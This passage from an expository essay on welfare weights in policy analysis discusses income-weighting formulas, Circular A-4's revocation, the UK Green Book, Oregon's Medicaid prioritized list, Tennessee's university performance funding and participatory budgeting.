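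People also consider things other than income. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, asked Americans online which of several people most deserved help. Respondents ranked people who were disabled or looking for work well above people who were not looking for work, even when all were poor, a ranking that no formula based on income alone can reproduce.

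### Reading weights off decisions

An analyst can infer politicians' weights from their choices instead of asking for them. The United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) recommended this in *Guidelines for Project Evaluation* (1972), written by the economists Dasgupta, Marglin and Sen for developing countries. In its *bottom-up* method, planners present ministers with alternative projects and work out which weights would justify the ministers' choice.

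Suppose a minister must choose between a project that brings benefits of 100 to rich people and one that brings 70 to poor people. If benefits to the rich have a weight of 1 and the minister chooses the second project, the weight on benefits to the poor must be above 100/70, or about 1.43. If the minister later chooses a project that would bring 100 to the rich over one that would bring 50 to the poor, the weight must be below 2. Further choices narrow the range, and planners can apply the result to smaller projects that never reach the minister. They can also point out when a new choice contradicts earlier ones.

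*Inverse-optimum* studies apply the same idea to taxes. They assume that a government has chosen the best tax system by its own standards, then work out what those standards must be. Suppose a higher top tax rate would at first take an extra dollar from top earners, who would then work less or shelter some income, costing the government 50 cents of that dollar. If the government considers the present rate ideal, it must value the remaining 50 cents as much as the dollar top earners would lose. It therefore values a dollar held by top earners half as much as a dollar of revenue.

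In general, the weight on top earners is

g = 1 − aeτ/(1 − τ).

Here τ is the top tax rate, e measures how strongly reported income responds to taxes, and a measures how quickly the number of people falls as income rises at the top. With a tax rate of 50 percent and a equal to 2, an e of 0.25 gives a weight of 0.5, and an e of 0.5 gives zero. An e of 0.6 gives −0.2, which would mean that the government is willing to lose revenue to make the rich poorer. More likely, the government has misjudged how people respond to taxes, and the negative weight reflects that mistake rather than the government's values.

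The Netherlands is unusually well suited to such a study because Dutch parties submit detailed plans to the official economic forecasting bureau, the CPB, before elections. *Revealed Social Preferences of Dutch Political Parties* (Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman, 2017) uses the plans for the 2002 election to calculate how much weight each party gave to people at different income levels. Every party gave more weight to people with middle incomes than to the poor, and almost none to the rich. The parties' weights were also close to those implied by the existing tax system.

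These results contradict most people's stated views and the standard formula, in which no positive value of ε gives a middle-income household more weight than a poor one. Jacobs, Jongen and Zoutman think politics explains the pattern, since middle-income voters are numerous and a party that wants to win has reason to favor them. The weights may therefore reflect how parties compete for votes more than what those parties consider fair.

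Hendren's *Measuring Economic Efficiency Using Inverse-Optimum Weights* (2020) instead interprets such weights as a measure of the cost of moving money between income groups through the tax system. It estimates that in the United States a dollar of benefit to the poor should count roughly 1.5 to 2 times as much as a dollar to the rich. The formula with an ε of 1.4 gives someone at half the median income about seven times the weight of someone at twice the median. The truck route passes with a ratio of 2 and fails with a ratio of 7, since $300 is more than 2 × $100 but less than 7 × $100. The results differ partly because Hendren's ratio shows whether the winners could compensate the losers through taxes, while the formula's ratio shows whether the change is an improvement if they don't.

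Inferring welfare weights from past policy can turn the results of lobbying into official weights. Suppose landowners persuade a minister to choose an irrigation scheme worth 60 units to them over one worth 100 to farm laborers. A planner who assumed this choice reflected the minister's welfare weights would conclude that a unit of benefit to laborers counts at most 0.6 times as much as a unit to landowners. Applying that weight to the next ten projects would repeat the favor without further lobbying. The same would happen if the minister had chosen the scheme because of a bad forecast. If the planner also updated the weight after every decision, each favor would make the next one easier to justify.

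Inferred weights also cannot be used to criticize the policy they come from. The weights inferred from a tax system are the ones that would make that system optimal, so an analyst who wants to know whether taxes are too high needs weights from another source.

### Circular A-4 and its short life

The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) tells federal agencies how to compare the costs and benefits of new regulations in *Circular A-4*. The 2003 version, which agencies used for 20 years, had no income weights. OMB published a draft revision in April 2023 and a final one on November 9, 2023. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) reports that both the draft and the final version suggested weighting costs and benefits by income with an elasticity of 1.4. OMB said this figure came from the most up-to-date and comprehensive survey of the literature and was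 robust to modeling choices.

The weights were optional. An agency that used them also had to present "traditionally weighted" estimates, OMB's term for sums in which every dollar counts the same. It could treat the estimate that used the optional weights as its main result, unless that estimate was less informative about the regulation's effects on welfare. A footnote also allowed agencies to use a different elasticity if it suited a particular regulation better.

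President Trump's executive order of January 31, 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), required OMB's director to revoke the new Circular and reinstate the old one. The White House list of budget memoranda dates the revocation to February 12. OMB had also put the weights into Circular A-94, its guidance on federal programs. *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) revoked that version on April 8 and restored the one from 1992.

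Commentators disagree about how long the revised Circular A-4 lasted, partly because it took effect in stages:

| Starting point | Date | Time until February 12, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OMB publishes the final version | November 9, 2023 | About 15 months |
| It applies to proposed rules | March 1, 2024 | About 11 and a half months |
| It applies to most final rules | January 1, 2025 | Six weeks |

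The Circular applied from March 2024 to direct final and interim final rules, which agencies could issue without the usual proposal stage. *Guidance Is Not Enough* dates the revision's end to January 2025, the month of the executive order. Viscusi writes that the revision was in place for "a little over 2 months", which doesn't fit any of the starting dates in the table.

OMB's weights were fixed but had no protection against a change of government, and one memo was enough to replace them. A central banker whose weights differ from the public's, by contrast, can serve out a term.

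### What the peer reviewers advised

OMB had asked nine outside experts to review the draft, and eight of them advised agencies to use the ordinary sum as their main estimate. The ninth, Christina Romer, took no position on this point. This tally comes from Blomquist (2025), *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, which quotes each reviewer. Blomquist was also a reviewer and opposed making weighted estimates the main result, so the summary isn't neutral, but the quotations support the tally. Cordes (2026), another reviewer, counts only eight reviewers in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*.

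Few of them rejected weights altogether. Kenneth Gillingham strongly recommended allowing a weighted analysis as a supplement, but thought the research was too preliminary for anything more. Cary Coglianese also favored a supplement and found the draft too permissive. Joseph Aldy worried that a weighted total would look like a "black box" because it doesn't show whether a rule helps or harms the poorest tenth of households. Blomquist feared that encouraging analysts to put weights in the main estimate would push them toward serving their agency's goals and make them somewhat less objective.

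Scott Farrow pointed out that transfers generally cancel out only when ε is zero. With an ε of 1.4, moving a dollar from someone at twice the median income to someone at half the median adds about 2.26 weighted dollars. A regulation could waste 85 percent of the money it took from the richer person and still pass a weighted cost-benefit test. Economists who oppose weights usually conclude that governments should redistribute through taxes and benefits, which waste less. This objection is weaker when nobody intends to use taxes to redistribute.

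Viscusi, another reviewer, wanted OMB to delete the section on weights. He thought OMB had imposed an arbitrary social welfare function that lacked general support, so the weights expressed one administration's values rather than society's. In July 2023 he told OMB that changes such as this one would give the Circular a longer useful life. After the revocation, he wrote that any Republican administration would probably have revoked the Circular, and that the weights would probably have led a centrist Democratic one to do the same.

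His prediction about Republicans was correct, but unpopularity with the next administration doesn't show that a weight is wrong. The case for Viscusi's position is that agencies need guidance that successive governments can accept, and the 2003 version had served both parties. But they may have accepted it partly because a weight of 1 on every dollar doesn't look like a value choice.

### The weights in an unweighted analysis

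In *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective*, Acland (2025) argues that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is biased against poor people. If two people would benefit equally from a cleaner river, the poorer one will usually offer less money for it, so the analysis records a smaller benefit. Weights are meant to correct this. Leaving them out means setting ε to zero, and no estimate in this section suggests that people value money that way. Acland's argument is convincing on this point. The unweighted sum can still be useful as a measure of what people would pay, but not as a measure of well-being.

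Agencies already depart from the unweighted sum when they value safety. They use the *value of a statistical life*, the total that a large group would pay for small reductions in risk that together prevent one expected death. Richer people would pay more, but agencies apply the same average to everyone. If a worker at half the median income would pay half the average amount, using the average has the same effect as giving that worker's own valuation a weight of 2. Viscusi reports that for workers at the tenth percentile of income, the average is 1.9 times the value their own incomes would imply.

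Adding an income weight to a value of life that is the same for everyone would count the adjustment twice. In this example, the worker's combined weight would be 2 × 2.6, or about 5.3. In the final Circular, OMB therefore told agencies not to do this. It reasoned that the amount people will pay for safety also rises with income at an elasticity of 1.4, so the common value already contained the right weight.

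Most of the estimates Viscusi cites are much lower, around 0.25 to 0.63, although one is 1.4. If the true figure is 0.6, the common value gives someone at half the median income an implicit weight of 2^0.6, or about 1.5. The Circular's formula would give the same person a weight of 2.6 for a saving in time or money. This unintended difference would give a regulation that made poor workers safer less credit than one that saved them an equally valuable amount of time.

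Several reviewers preferred to report costs and benefits separately for each income group. Romer wanted agencies to do this before applying any weights, and Viscusi wanted OMB to set standard income categories so that readers could compare analyses from different agencies. For the truck route, officials would report a gain of $300 for each richer household and a loss of $100 for each poorer one. Readers could then apply their own weights, and a new administration wouldn't have to repeat the analysis. This form of decision support leaves the final trade-off to politicians, who may make it without stating a weight.

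### The Green Book's weights

Britain has kept its weights. HM Treasury published *The Green Book 2026* (2026), its manual for appraising public spending, on February 5, 2026, and withdrew the earlier editions. The manual uses the same formula with an exponent of 1.3. For a group with 60 percent of the median income, the weight is (1/0.6)^1.3, or about 1.94, so an extra £1,000 for that group counts as £1,940. Analysts first adjust incomes for household size and composition, because a single person lives better on a given income than a family of four. They must show the weighted and unweighted estimates side by side.

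The same elasticity has another use in the Green Book. The rate at which analysts discount future benefits depends partly on how much richer future people will be, since an extra pound will mean less to them. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review that the Treasury commissioned, give the formula for the standard rate:

r = δ + μg + L = 0.5% + 1 × 2% + 1% = 3.5%.

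In this formula, δ is impatience, g is the expected growth of consumption per person, L allows for catastrophes, and μ is the elasticity, which the Treasury sets at 1. If one person alive today has twice another's income, an elasticity of 1.3 makes their weights differ by a factor of 2^1.3, or about 2.5. The factor is only 2 if the second person is twice as rich because of economic growth. Using 1.3 for discounting as well would raise the discount rate to 4.1 percent and reduce the value today of a £1,000 benefit in 30 years from £356 to about £300.

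Freeman and Groom think the evidence for Britain supports a value between 1 and 1.5, and recommend 1.25 for both uses. Their proposals are not Treasury policy. The change would lower the weight for the group at 60 percent of the median only from 1.94 to 1.89. The inconsistency affected the discount rate more, and was harder to notice there.

The review also found that the 2 percent growth rate, which came from the years 1949 to 1999, had become outdated. Freeman and Groom think 1.5 percent is now more realistic. They recommend reviewing the numbers at least every five years, and sooner if growth forecasts change substantially. Between reviews, they want the Treasury to state a single discount rate for each level of risk and length of time, without testing alternatives. That would stop departments from picking a convenient rate, but it would also hide how much a result depends on the Treasury's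 choice.

### Applying the weights

An official formula still leaves some value choices open. Acland reports a range of 1.2 to 2.0 for ε from recent research and uses the midpoint, 1.6. At very low incomes, the weights become so large that effects on the poorest people can outweigh everything else. Acland therefore caps the weights at 5, and also sets a floor of 0.2. The limits apply to incomes below about $14,000 and above about $140,000, after taxes, benefits and an adjustment for household size. About 85 percent of American households fall in between. Acland admits that the limits are arbitrary and sometimes make a noticeable difference to the result.

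Technical details can matter as much as the elasticity. Analysts often know only how many people fall into broad income bands, so they use the weight at the middle of each band. Suppose a band runs from a quarter to three quarters of the median income, with people spread evenly across it. With an ε of 1.4, the weight at the middle is 2.6, but the average weight is 3.1, because weights rise steeply as income falls. Acland's quick correction averages the middle weight with the mean of the weights at the two ends, which gives 3.4 here and is too high. Narrower bands would reduce both errors. While the midpoint method understates the weights of poor households, using income before taxes and benefits overstates them, because it makes these households look poorer than they are.

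In 2024 Acland worked at the US Food and Drug Administration on the first weighted analysis to appear in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. Other examples are scarce. *Improving Distributional Analysis in Regulatory Evaluation* (2025) suggests that agencies work with the National Science Foundation to produce analyses that others can copy.

Officials can also game optional weights. The American Circular let agencies decide when to analyze effects on different groups and which groups to consider. The appraisal guide from Britain's housing ministry (MHCLG) describes weights as most relevant to policies that benefit people on low incomes relatively more. If officials use weights only for such policies, the weights will raise the scores of projects that help the poor but never lower the scores of projects that harm them, so the truck route would still go ahead.

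In *Distribution Incidence Research*, a report for Britain's Department for Transport, Batley (2026) finds the case for welfare weights persuasive but notes that official analysts rarely use them anywhere in the world, and never in transport. Few traffic models separate travelers by income, and those that do can take much longer to run. The department had developed a substitute that assigns weights by the type, purpose and length of a trip. But rich and poor people who make similar trips would get the same weight, which suppresses the differences the weights are supposed to capture.

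It is harder to find out who ends up with the benefit. If a faster bus line makes a poor district more attractive, landlords there can raise the rent. A tenant at half the median income may save £500 worth of time a year but pay £400 more in rent. The Green Book's formula would value the time saved at about £1,230, although most of the gain has gone to a landlord who may be rich.

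## Public budgets set by formula, by negotiation and by vote

A welfare weight helps officials judge one project at a time, but a government also has to divide its whole budget among uses such as hospitals, universities and roads. It can write the trade-offs into a formula, leave them to bargaining among agencies and legislators, or let residents vote on them. Nobody appears to have randomly assigned governments to fixed or learned budget weights, so the evidence comes from the histories of particular systems and from comparisons between places that chose different systems.

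### Program budgeting

Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, introduced the Planning-Programming-Budgeting System (PPBS) at the Pentagon in 1961, and President Johnson extended it to civilian agencies in 1965. An agency had to state its objectives, group its spending into programs that served them, estimate each program's costs and results over several years, and compare alternatives before asking for money. A transport department, for instance, would compare guardrails, driver training and ambulances as ways to reduce road deaths, instead of following the older practice of asking for slightly more money for each of its offices.

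Suppose a department could spend the same money on guardrails that save ten lives or on a bus line that saves a million hours of travel. To choose, it has to decide, at least roughly, how many hours are worth a life, although the Planning, Programming, and Budgeting System (PPBS) didn't require agencies to publish a number for each trade-off.

The political economist Charles Lindblom had already argued in *The Science of "Muddling" Through* (1959) that officials can't settle such questions in advance. He imagines an administrator who has to make policy on inflation. The administrator could list every relevant value, such as full employment, reasonable profits and the protection of small savings, and work out how much of one is worth how much of another. The administrator would then compare all possible policies, from strict central control to removing all public controls. Alternatively, the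 administrator could aim to keep prices level, bear one or two other goals in mind, and compare a few policies that differ slightly from the present one.

Lindblom defended the second method. Suppose two policies do equally well on most objectives, but one gives slightly more employment and the other slightly lower inflation. An official only has to decide whether the extra employment is worth the extra inflation. That judgment may not hold when unemployment is much higher, so a general weight would be of little use even if the official could state one. The University of Utah's *Muddling Through"?*, a summary of the two methods, describes choosing values and analyzing policies as separate steps in the first and closely intertwined in the second. Swing weighting also ties a weight to the options being compared.

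Lindblom also pointed out that people can agree on a policy without agreeing on weights. Liberals in Congress supported larger public pensions because they wanted a stronger welfare state, and conservatives supported them because they hoped unions would then demand less from private employers. If the two groups had been required to settle the objectives first, they might have ended up in a dispute instead.

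The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a related case against PPBS. Acquisition Talk's *Has program budgeting failed the world over?* (2020) reproduces a passage in which he argues that program budgeting has failed everywhere because it requires people to trace causes and consequences across all important areas of policy, which is "beyond individual or collective human capacity". He preferred organizations whose mistakes are easy to notice and reverse. Congress had kept funding agencies by the old categories, so the program documents had little influence on what it approved. The Nixon administration stopped requiring them from civilian agencies in 1971.

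David Novick, who had helped develop program budgeting at the RAND Corporation, gave a less damning explanation in *Program Analysis Revisited* (1971). He reported that the largest single problem was recruiting and training analysts, and that managers rarely asked for analysis except in a crisis. The Pentagon, which had more analysts than most departments, kept a version of the system for decades. That counts against Wildavsky's claim that program budgeting can't work anywhere, though it doesn't show that the system improved the Pentagon's decisions.

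### The weights in an incremental budget

Negotiated budgets have trade-offs too. Suppose a city gives $90 million to its roads agency and $10 million to its bus agency, and raises each by 3 percent a year because that seems fair. After ten years the combined annual budget has grown by $34.4 million, with $31 million of the increase going to roads and $3.4 million to buses. The city has kept the proportions of an old budget without anyone deciding that roads deserved nine of every ten new dollars.

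Keeping a city's budget proportions fixed is a hidden value choice, and the budget can drift from residents' needs if they come to rely more on buses. Negotiation allows the city to correct the proportions, but only when someone has enough influence to demand it. According to *Assessing incrementalism*, a review of the debate, Lindblom's 1979 reply to critics hinted that elites dominated such decisions, and his later work went further. Officials who adjust the budget in small steps may therefore learn more about the priorities of organized interests than about those of bus passengers.

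Stating objectives would make the city's choice easier to see, but it wouldn't prevent gaming. An agency that wants to build a dam can state an objective that only a dam will meet. In a negotiated budget, the same agency can ask for more than it needs, expecting the legislature to cut the request. I find the reply to Lindblom convincing as a case for publishing what each group gets, which a government can do without first agreeing on a complete set of weights.

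### Oregon's first formula

Oregon tried to make such choices explicit in Medicaid, the American public health insurance program for people with low incomes. In 1989 its legislature created a Health Services Commission with 11 members, including five physicians, to rank treatments in order of importance. Legislators would then draw a line across the list according to the money available, and Medicaid would cover the treatments above it. More people could also join the program.

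*A Brief History of Health Services Prioritization in Oregon*, by two state officials, DiPrete and Coffman, describes how the commission collected its information. Hundreds of specialists estimated what would happen to patients with and without each treatment, mostly from clinical experience because outcome studies were scarce. The commission also held 12 public hearings and about 50 focus groups, and surveyed 1,001 residents by telephone.

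*Oregon's Survey of Public Health-State Preferences*, an appendix to a congressional evaluation, explains the survey. Interviewers asked people to rate six limitations, such as needing help to eat, and 23 symptoms on a scale from 0 (as bad as death) to 100 (good health). The method came from a scale on which full health is 1 and each problem subtracts something. With weights from an earlier survey in California, someone who has a cough, spends most of the day in bed and can manage only self-care scores

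1 − 0.257 − 0.077 − 0.061 = 0.605.

A complete cure would therefore add 0.395 for each year it lasts. The commission's first formula divided the cost of a treatment by the improvement in health multiplied by its duration, and ranked the cheapest gains first. The physician David Hadorn published some of the figures in 1991:

| Treatment | Cost | Improvement | Years it lasts | Cost per year of full health |
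|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooth cap | $38 | 0.08 | 4 | about $119 |
| Surgery for ectopic pregnancy | $4,015 | 0.71 | 48 | about $118 |

Surgery for ectopic pregnancy, which can kill the patient, ranked next to tooth caps on the list because the two give about the same amount of health for the money. For the price of one operation, the state could buy 105 tooth caps. Each cap provides a gain of 0.08 of full health for 4 years, so 105 caps add up to about 34 years of full health, the same as the operation gives one woman. Ranking by cost per year of full health gets the most health out of a budget if the estimates are right and a year of health counts equally however many people share it.

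The commissioners, physicians and non-physicians alike, rejected the result. DiPrete and Coffman conclude that this kind of analysis can't address how important it is to treat a condition. That slightly overstates the problem, because the formula did give more credit for treating a severe condition. But it also let many small benefits add up to one large one, and the commissioners thought saving a life should come first.

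Poor data also contributed to the failure. The commission's chair, an accountant named Gregory, had expected a computer to do the job quickly. He told CancerNetwork that most of the necessary cost-effectiveness figures didn't exist, and called the first list, which had diaper rash near the top, "disastrous". The episode therefore doesn't show how well a formula would work with good estimates, though better data wouldn't have settled whether 105 tooth caps are worth a life.

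### Categories, hand adjustments and public values

The commission next grouped treatments into 17 categories and ranked the categories, relying first on what the public had said. Treatments that prevent death and lead to full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments with little or no effect on quality of life last. Within each category, the commission ranked treatments by effectiveness and cost. Members then moved individual items by hand. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the resulting list had 709 items, with treatment for bacterial pneumonia at the top and treatment for babies born without brains at the bottom.

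The survey had little influence on Oregon's ranking. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in *OTA Releases Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992) that the ranking ultimately depended on the commissioners' judgments. According to the appendix, the measured benefit of a treatment was not an important factor.

The federal government still objected to the survey and rejected Oregon's plan in August 1992. HHS's *Medicaid* (1992), a set of papers explaining the decision, gives discrimination against disabled people as the main reason. If the public rates life in a wheelchair at 0.7, saving someone who uses a wheelchair adds 0.7 for each further year of life, while saving someone in full health adds 1. Respondents who thought they were only describing how bad a condition is would have helped decide whose life Oregon should save first.

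DiPrete and Coffman deny that the method was biased, but they report that the commission had to remove the survey results. Federal officials allowed it to consider only whether a treatment prevents death and what it costs. The commissioners then used their own judgment to restore many of the values people had expressed at meetings and in the survey. According to the Oregon Health Services Commission's *2006 Biennial Review of the Prioritized List*, they adjusted about 75 percent of the items by hand after the computer sorted them. Removing the survey's explicit weights thus made it harder to tell why one treatment ranked above another. The list went into use in February 1994.

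### The 2006 weights

The commission revised the list every two years to take account of new evidence, and moved cochlear implants up, for example, when results improved. In 2006 it replaced the method as well, because it wanted to favor prevention and the management of chronic disease. The new formula was

score = category weight × total impact × effectiveness × need for service.

Maternity and newborn care had a weight of 100, prevention 95, chronic disease management 75, treatment of fatal conditions 40, treatment of nonfatal conditions 20, and conditions that get better on their own 5. Total impact was the sum of ratings for healthy years of life, suffering, effects on other people and the vulnerability of the patients, plus, in two categories, a rating for preventing complications. Schizophrenia scored 75 × (8 + 4 + 4 + 0) × 3 × 1 = 3,600. A mild sprain scored 5 × (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) × 2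 × 0.1 = 2.

If the commission had classed treatment for schizophrenia as care for a nonfatal condition, the same ratings would have given it 960 points. The treatment's zero for vulnerability also seems odd, since the criterion was supposed to cover people with debilitating illnesses. A rating of 5 would have raised the score to 4,725. A small number of physicians chose each rating, so the scores depended on their choices as well as on the published weights.

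Under this method, the commission moved fewer than 5 percent of the items by hand, but it did not necessarily use less judgment than in 1994. A work group chose to apply category weights because they put most items roughly where members thought they belonged, so the weights replaced many of the corrections that members had once made one at a time. Planners who infer a minister's weights from past decisions do something similar. Published weights of 40 for fatal conditions and 75 for chronic disease management are at least easier to challenge than hundreds of separate moves.

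The commission's outside consultation was limited. It sent a survey to more than 200 physicians, hospitals and other interested parties, but only 31 replied, 30 of whom supported the new emphasis. Focus groups raised no objection.

The new order was very different, but it hardly changed what Medicaid covered. Schizophrenia rose from line 159 to line 27, but patients had coverage either way because both positions were above the funding line, which was at about 530 on the old list and the equivalent of 503 on the new, shorter one. Similarly, the town in the earlier example builds the same road whether its weight on speed is 0.6 or 0.95. The Independence Institute, a think tank, objected that Oregon's priorities were drifting toward politically popular care and away from saving lives in immediate danger. The weights did shift that way, but a deliberate change isn't necessarily drift, and patients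 would have lost care only if the legislature had moved the funding line far up the list.

### Limits of the list

Legislators could move the funding line but not change the order, which made it harder for them to favor a particular disease or clinic. Doctors may still have been able to get around the ranking, because a patient's coverage depended on the recorded diagnosis. The commission wrote guidelines for conditions such as psoriasis, where one billing code covered both mild and severe cases.

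The list also controlled less money than its supporters had hoped. Diagnosis was always covered, many expensive treatments ranked high, and the federal government was reluctant to let Oregon move the line when revenue fell. In 2007 DiPrete and Coffman reported an actuary's estimate that the funded part cost about 90 percent as much as the whole list. The state also ended up cutting eligibility and payments to providers, which the list was supposed to prevent.

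A federal requirement means Oregon must stop using the ranking to decide coverage by January 1, 2027. The Oregon Health Authority's *Notice of Intent* (2026) sets out how the state will comply and lists 641 lines, of which 470 are funded. From then on, officials and health plans will approve treatments based on medical necessity. Oregon will keep the list as clinical guidance, but the agency told legislators in February that federal officials had confirmed that a treatment's rank can no longer determine whether a patient gets it.

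*Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon’s Prioritized List* (2025), published by COHO, an association of health plans, reports that six of 11 members of a state work group voted to keep the ranking if that was legal. The state expects the additional services to raise its payments to health plans by about 0.7 percent. If that is right, the line between funded and unfunded care had been saving very little money, although it could determine whether Medicaid paid for a patient's treatment.

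### How Tennessee pays its universities

State governments in the United States used to fund public universities largely by enrollment. *Performance funding* instead pays universities for results such as degrees. Tennessee relies on it more than most states do, and its current system, adopted in 2010, distributes nearly all of its university funding this way. About 60 percent of the previous formula depended on enrollment, according to the Tennessee Higher Education Commission, which runs the system.

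SCORE, a Tennessee education advocacy group, describes how the state divides the money among institutions. The state measures outcomes such as students who reach 30, 60 and 90 credit hours, degrees awarded, the six-year graduation rate and research funding. Results for certain groups, including low-income and adult students, count extra. Officials put the outcomes on comparable scales, multiply them by weights that depend on the institution's mission, and average the totals over three years. An institution's share depends on how fast its total grows compared with other institutions' totals.

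Suppose two universities start with 100 points each, and one rises to 106 while the other rises to 110. The first university's share falls from 50 percent to 106/216, or about 49.1 percent, even though it improved. The three-year average also softens sudden changes. If a university goes from 100 points to 130 in one year, its average rises only to 110, so a lucky year, a short-lived trick and a real improvement all earn less at first.

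The mission weights are meant to avoid pushing every institution toward the same mix of outcomes. For example, a teaching university might score 80 on degrees and 20 on research, and a research university the opposite. With equal weights, each gets 50. With a weight of 0.8 on its specialty and 0.2 on the other outcome, each gets 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 20 = 68. This is fairer than judging a teaching university by its research, but it also rewards institutions for staying as they are.

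Colleges can't choose their own weights. Northeast State, a community college, explains that the weights follow the Carnegie classification, which groups US institutions by type, and that similar institutions have the same weights. In one version of the formula, Austin Peay State University and the University of Memphis both had weights of 3, 4.5 and 7.5 percent on students reaching 30, 60 and 90 credit hours. Later milestones counted for more, so a university gained more from a student who nearly finished than from one who left after the first year.

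By law, a committee reviews Tennessee's outcomes-based funding formula every year. But the Tennessee Higher Education Commission's *2020-2025 Outcomes-Based Funding Formula Recommendations* (2022) explains that most substantial changes wait for a review every five years so that the formula stays consistent. Between those reviews, new data change each university's share but not the weights. Universities can plan around known rules, and the state can regularly correct drift.

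The latest review shows that committee members and groups like SCORE can influence the weights. Committee members discussed job placement, the different costs of degrees, and whether the formula had become too complicated, according to minutes from the Tennessee Higher Education Commission. SCORE had developed a way to judge credentials by earnings, job growth and whether they lead to further study, and says it worked with state leaders to bring this into the formula. The commission's 2026–2030 review includes a "workforce investment premium" for eligible programs.

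SCORE's involvement was public, so this was not gaming. But an earnings test also contains a value choice. SCORE's threshold is median earnings of $43,196 after five years, and a program for nursery teachers might do a great deal of good and still fall below it. If the premium depends on such a test, a university will have a reason to expand better-paid fields even if the state needs more nursery teachers.

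### Degrees, certificates and admissions

Graduations can rise for many reasons, so researchers compare changes in states that adopt performance funding with changes elsewhere. If degrees rise by 8 percent in one state and by 7 percent in similar states without the policy, the estimated effect is 1 percentage point. This assumes that degrees would have grown at the same rate in all of these states without the policy. Tennessee, for example, began offering free community college in 2015, which makes the effect of its formula hard to isolate.

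*Performance-Based Funding in American Higher Education* (Ortagus, Kelchen and colleagues, 2020) reviewed this research, emphasizing studies with strong designs for identifying causes. It found that performance funding generally had no effect or a modest positive effect on retention and graduation. The evidence of unintended effects was stronger. InformEd States, a research project on higher-education policy, groups these effects into restricted access, a shift toward shorter programs, and wider funding gaps between institutions.

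A later review by Shin, Shim and colleagues (2023) covered 36 articles and also found no improvement in completion or equity. It suggests the policy may have some benefit in states that kept it for more than seven years. Colleges may need that long to change their courses and advising. But states have repeatedly adopted, dropped and readopted these policies, as *New Evidence on the Evolution and Landscape of Performance Funding* documents, and a state is more likely to keep a policy that seems to be working. This makes it hard to tell how much of any benefit comes from keeping the policy longer.

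In most states, performance decides only a small part of a university's funding, but tying more money to performance doesn't seem to have fixed the problem at two-year colleges. eLearningInside quotes a review by the researcher Amy Li, which found no increase in two-year associate degrees in Washington, Ohio or Tennessee. Policies that tied more than 5 percent of funding to performance were more likely to reduce these degrees than to increase them. Some colleges apparently steered students toward certificates, which take less time.

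Tennessee's overall record may be slightly better. According to a SCORE memo summarized in Tennessee Firefly's *SCORE memo notes need to update state higher-ed funding formula*, the formula has had a "small positive impact on student success", though not for all students or all outcomes. SCORE was campaigning to revise the formula rather than abolish it, so the memo is hardly neutral evidence, but it doesn't contradict the reviews.

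Four-year universities can improve some results by being more selective. Suppose a university admits 800 students with a 65 percent chance of graduating and 200 with a 40 percent chance. It can expect 520 + 80 = 600 graduates, a rate of 60 percent. If it rejects the second group, the rate rises to 65 percent but the number of graduates falls to 520. A formula that counts degrees discourages this, while one that rewards the graduation rate encourages it. But if the university can replace the 200 with better-prepared applicants who also have a 65 percent chance, it can expect 650 graduates at the higher rate, so it gains under either formula.

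In Indiana, Umbricht and colleagues found that universities became more selective under performance funding and enrolled fewer minority students. Extra credit for low-income students, as in Tennessee, means that universities lose more funding by rejecting them. In the example above, a weaker applicant has a 40 percent chance of earning a degree and a stronger one has a 65 percent chance, so each degree from the weaker group would have to count at least 1.625 times as much to remove the university's reason to prefer the stronger applicant. Officials need to know the graduation rates to calculate this premium, and those rates also depend on how much help the university gives students.

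A formula shared by all colleges can also treat unequal starting conditions as differences in performance. *Historically Black Colleges and Universities and Performance-Based Funding* (Burmicky et al., 2024) reports that the first generation of these policies harmed student performance at public colleges founded to educate Black Americans, and that these colleges still bear the effects of long underinvestment. The effects of newer policies are less certain. Mission weights can adjust for a college's purpose, but not for decades of state underfunding.

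### Participatory budgeting in Brazil

In *participatory budgeting*, residents help decide how to spend part of a public budget. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre began the practice in 1989. Residents met in district assemblies, ranked needs such as paving, housing and sanitation, and elected delegates who worked with officials on an investment plan. The process did not cover most salaries and other running costs.

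Porto Alegre combined votes with a formula that gave each district points for how highly residents ranked a need, how badly the district lacked the service, and how many people lived there. If the weights for these criteria are 5, 4 and 2, a district that scores 4, 2 and 3 for paving gets 20 + 8 + 6 = 34 points, and one that scores 3, 4 and 2 gets 15 + 16 + 4 = 35. The second district gets slightly more paving even though residents of the first ranked paving higher. A council of residents' representatives could revise the rules each year, so residents influenced both the scores and the weights.

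Sónia Gonçalves (2014) found that between 1990 and 2004, Brazilian municipalities with participatory budgeting raised the share of spending on health and sanitation by roughly 2 to 3 percentage points, and their infant mortality fell by about one to two deaths per 1,000 births relative to other municipalities. The extra spending could plausibly have caused this decline, since clean water and sewers prevent many of the infections that kill infants. Michael Touchton and Brian Wampler (2014) also linked participatory budgeting in large Brazilian cities to more health spending and lower infant mortality, with a stronger association where the program had lasted longer.

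Mayors chose whether to adopt the program, and those who did, many of them from the left-wing Workers' Party, may have cared more about poor districts anyway. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it. Even so, infant deaths are a much better measure of success than meeting attendance, and few other studies of learned priorities have an outcome this important.

The results also depend on who takes part. Surveys in Porto Alegre during the 1990s found that people at the assemblies were poorer on average than the city's population, which is unusual for public meetings. Residents whose streets had no sewer had a clear reason to attend. In a city where people vote online for parks and playgrounds, the participants may well be better off than average. If the same project wins in both cities, the two results could therefore reflect the priorities of very different groups.

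Annual voting can help a city notice when needs change, but a city can also suspend the process, as Porto Alegre did in 2017. The weights its residents had learned to negotiate were as vulnerable to a change of government as the income weights in Circular A-4.

### Project votes and equal shares

Many cities now let residents vote on a list of projects. Officials fund the projects in order of votes until the money runs out, which can leave a large minority with none of the projects it voted for.

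Suppose 1,000 people vote on how to spend $100,000, and every project costs $30,000. The 600 voters in the north all support three northern projects, and the 400 in the south all support one southern project. The three northern projects win and use $90,000, so the southern voters, who are 40 percent of the electorate, get nothing.

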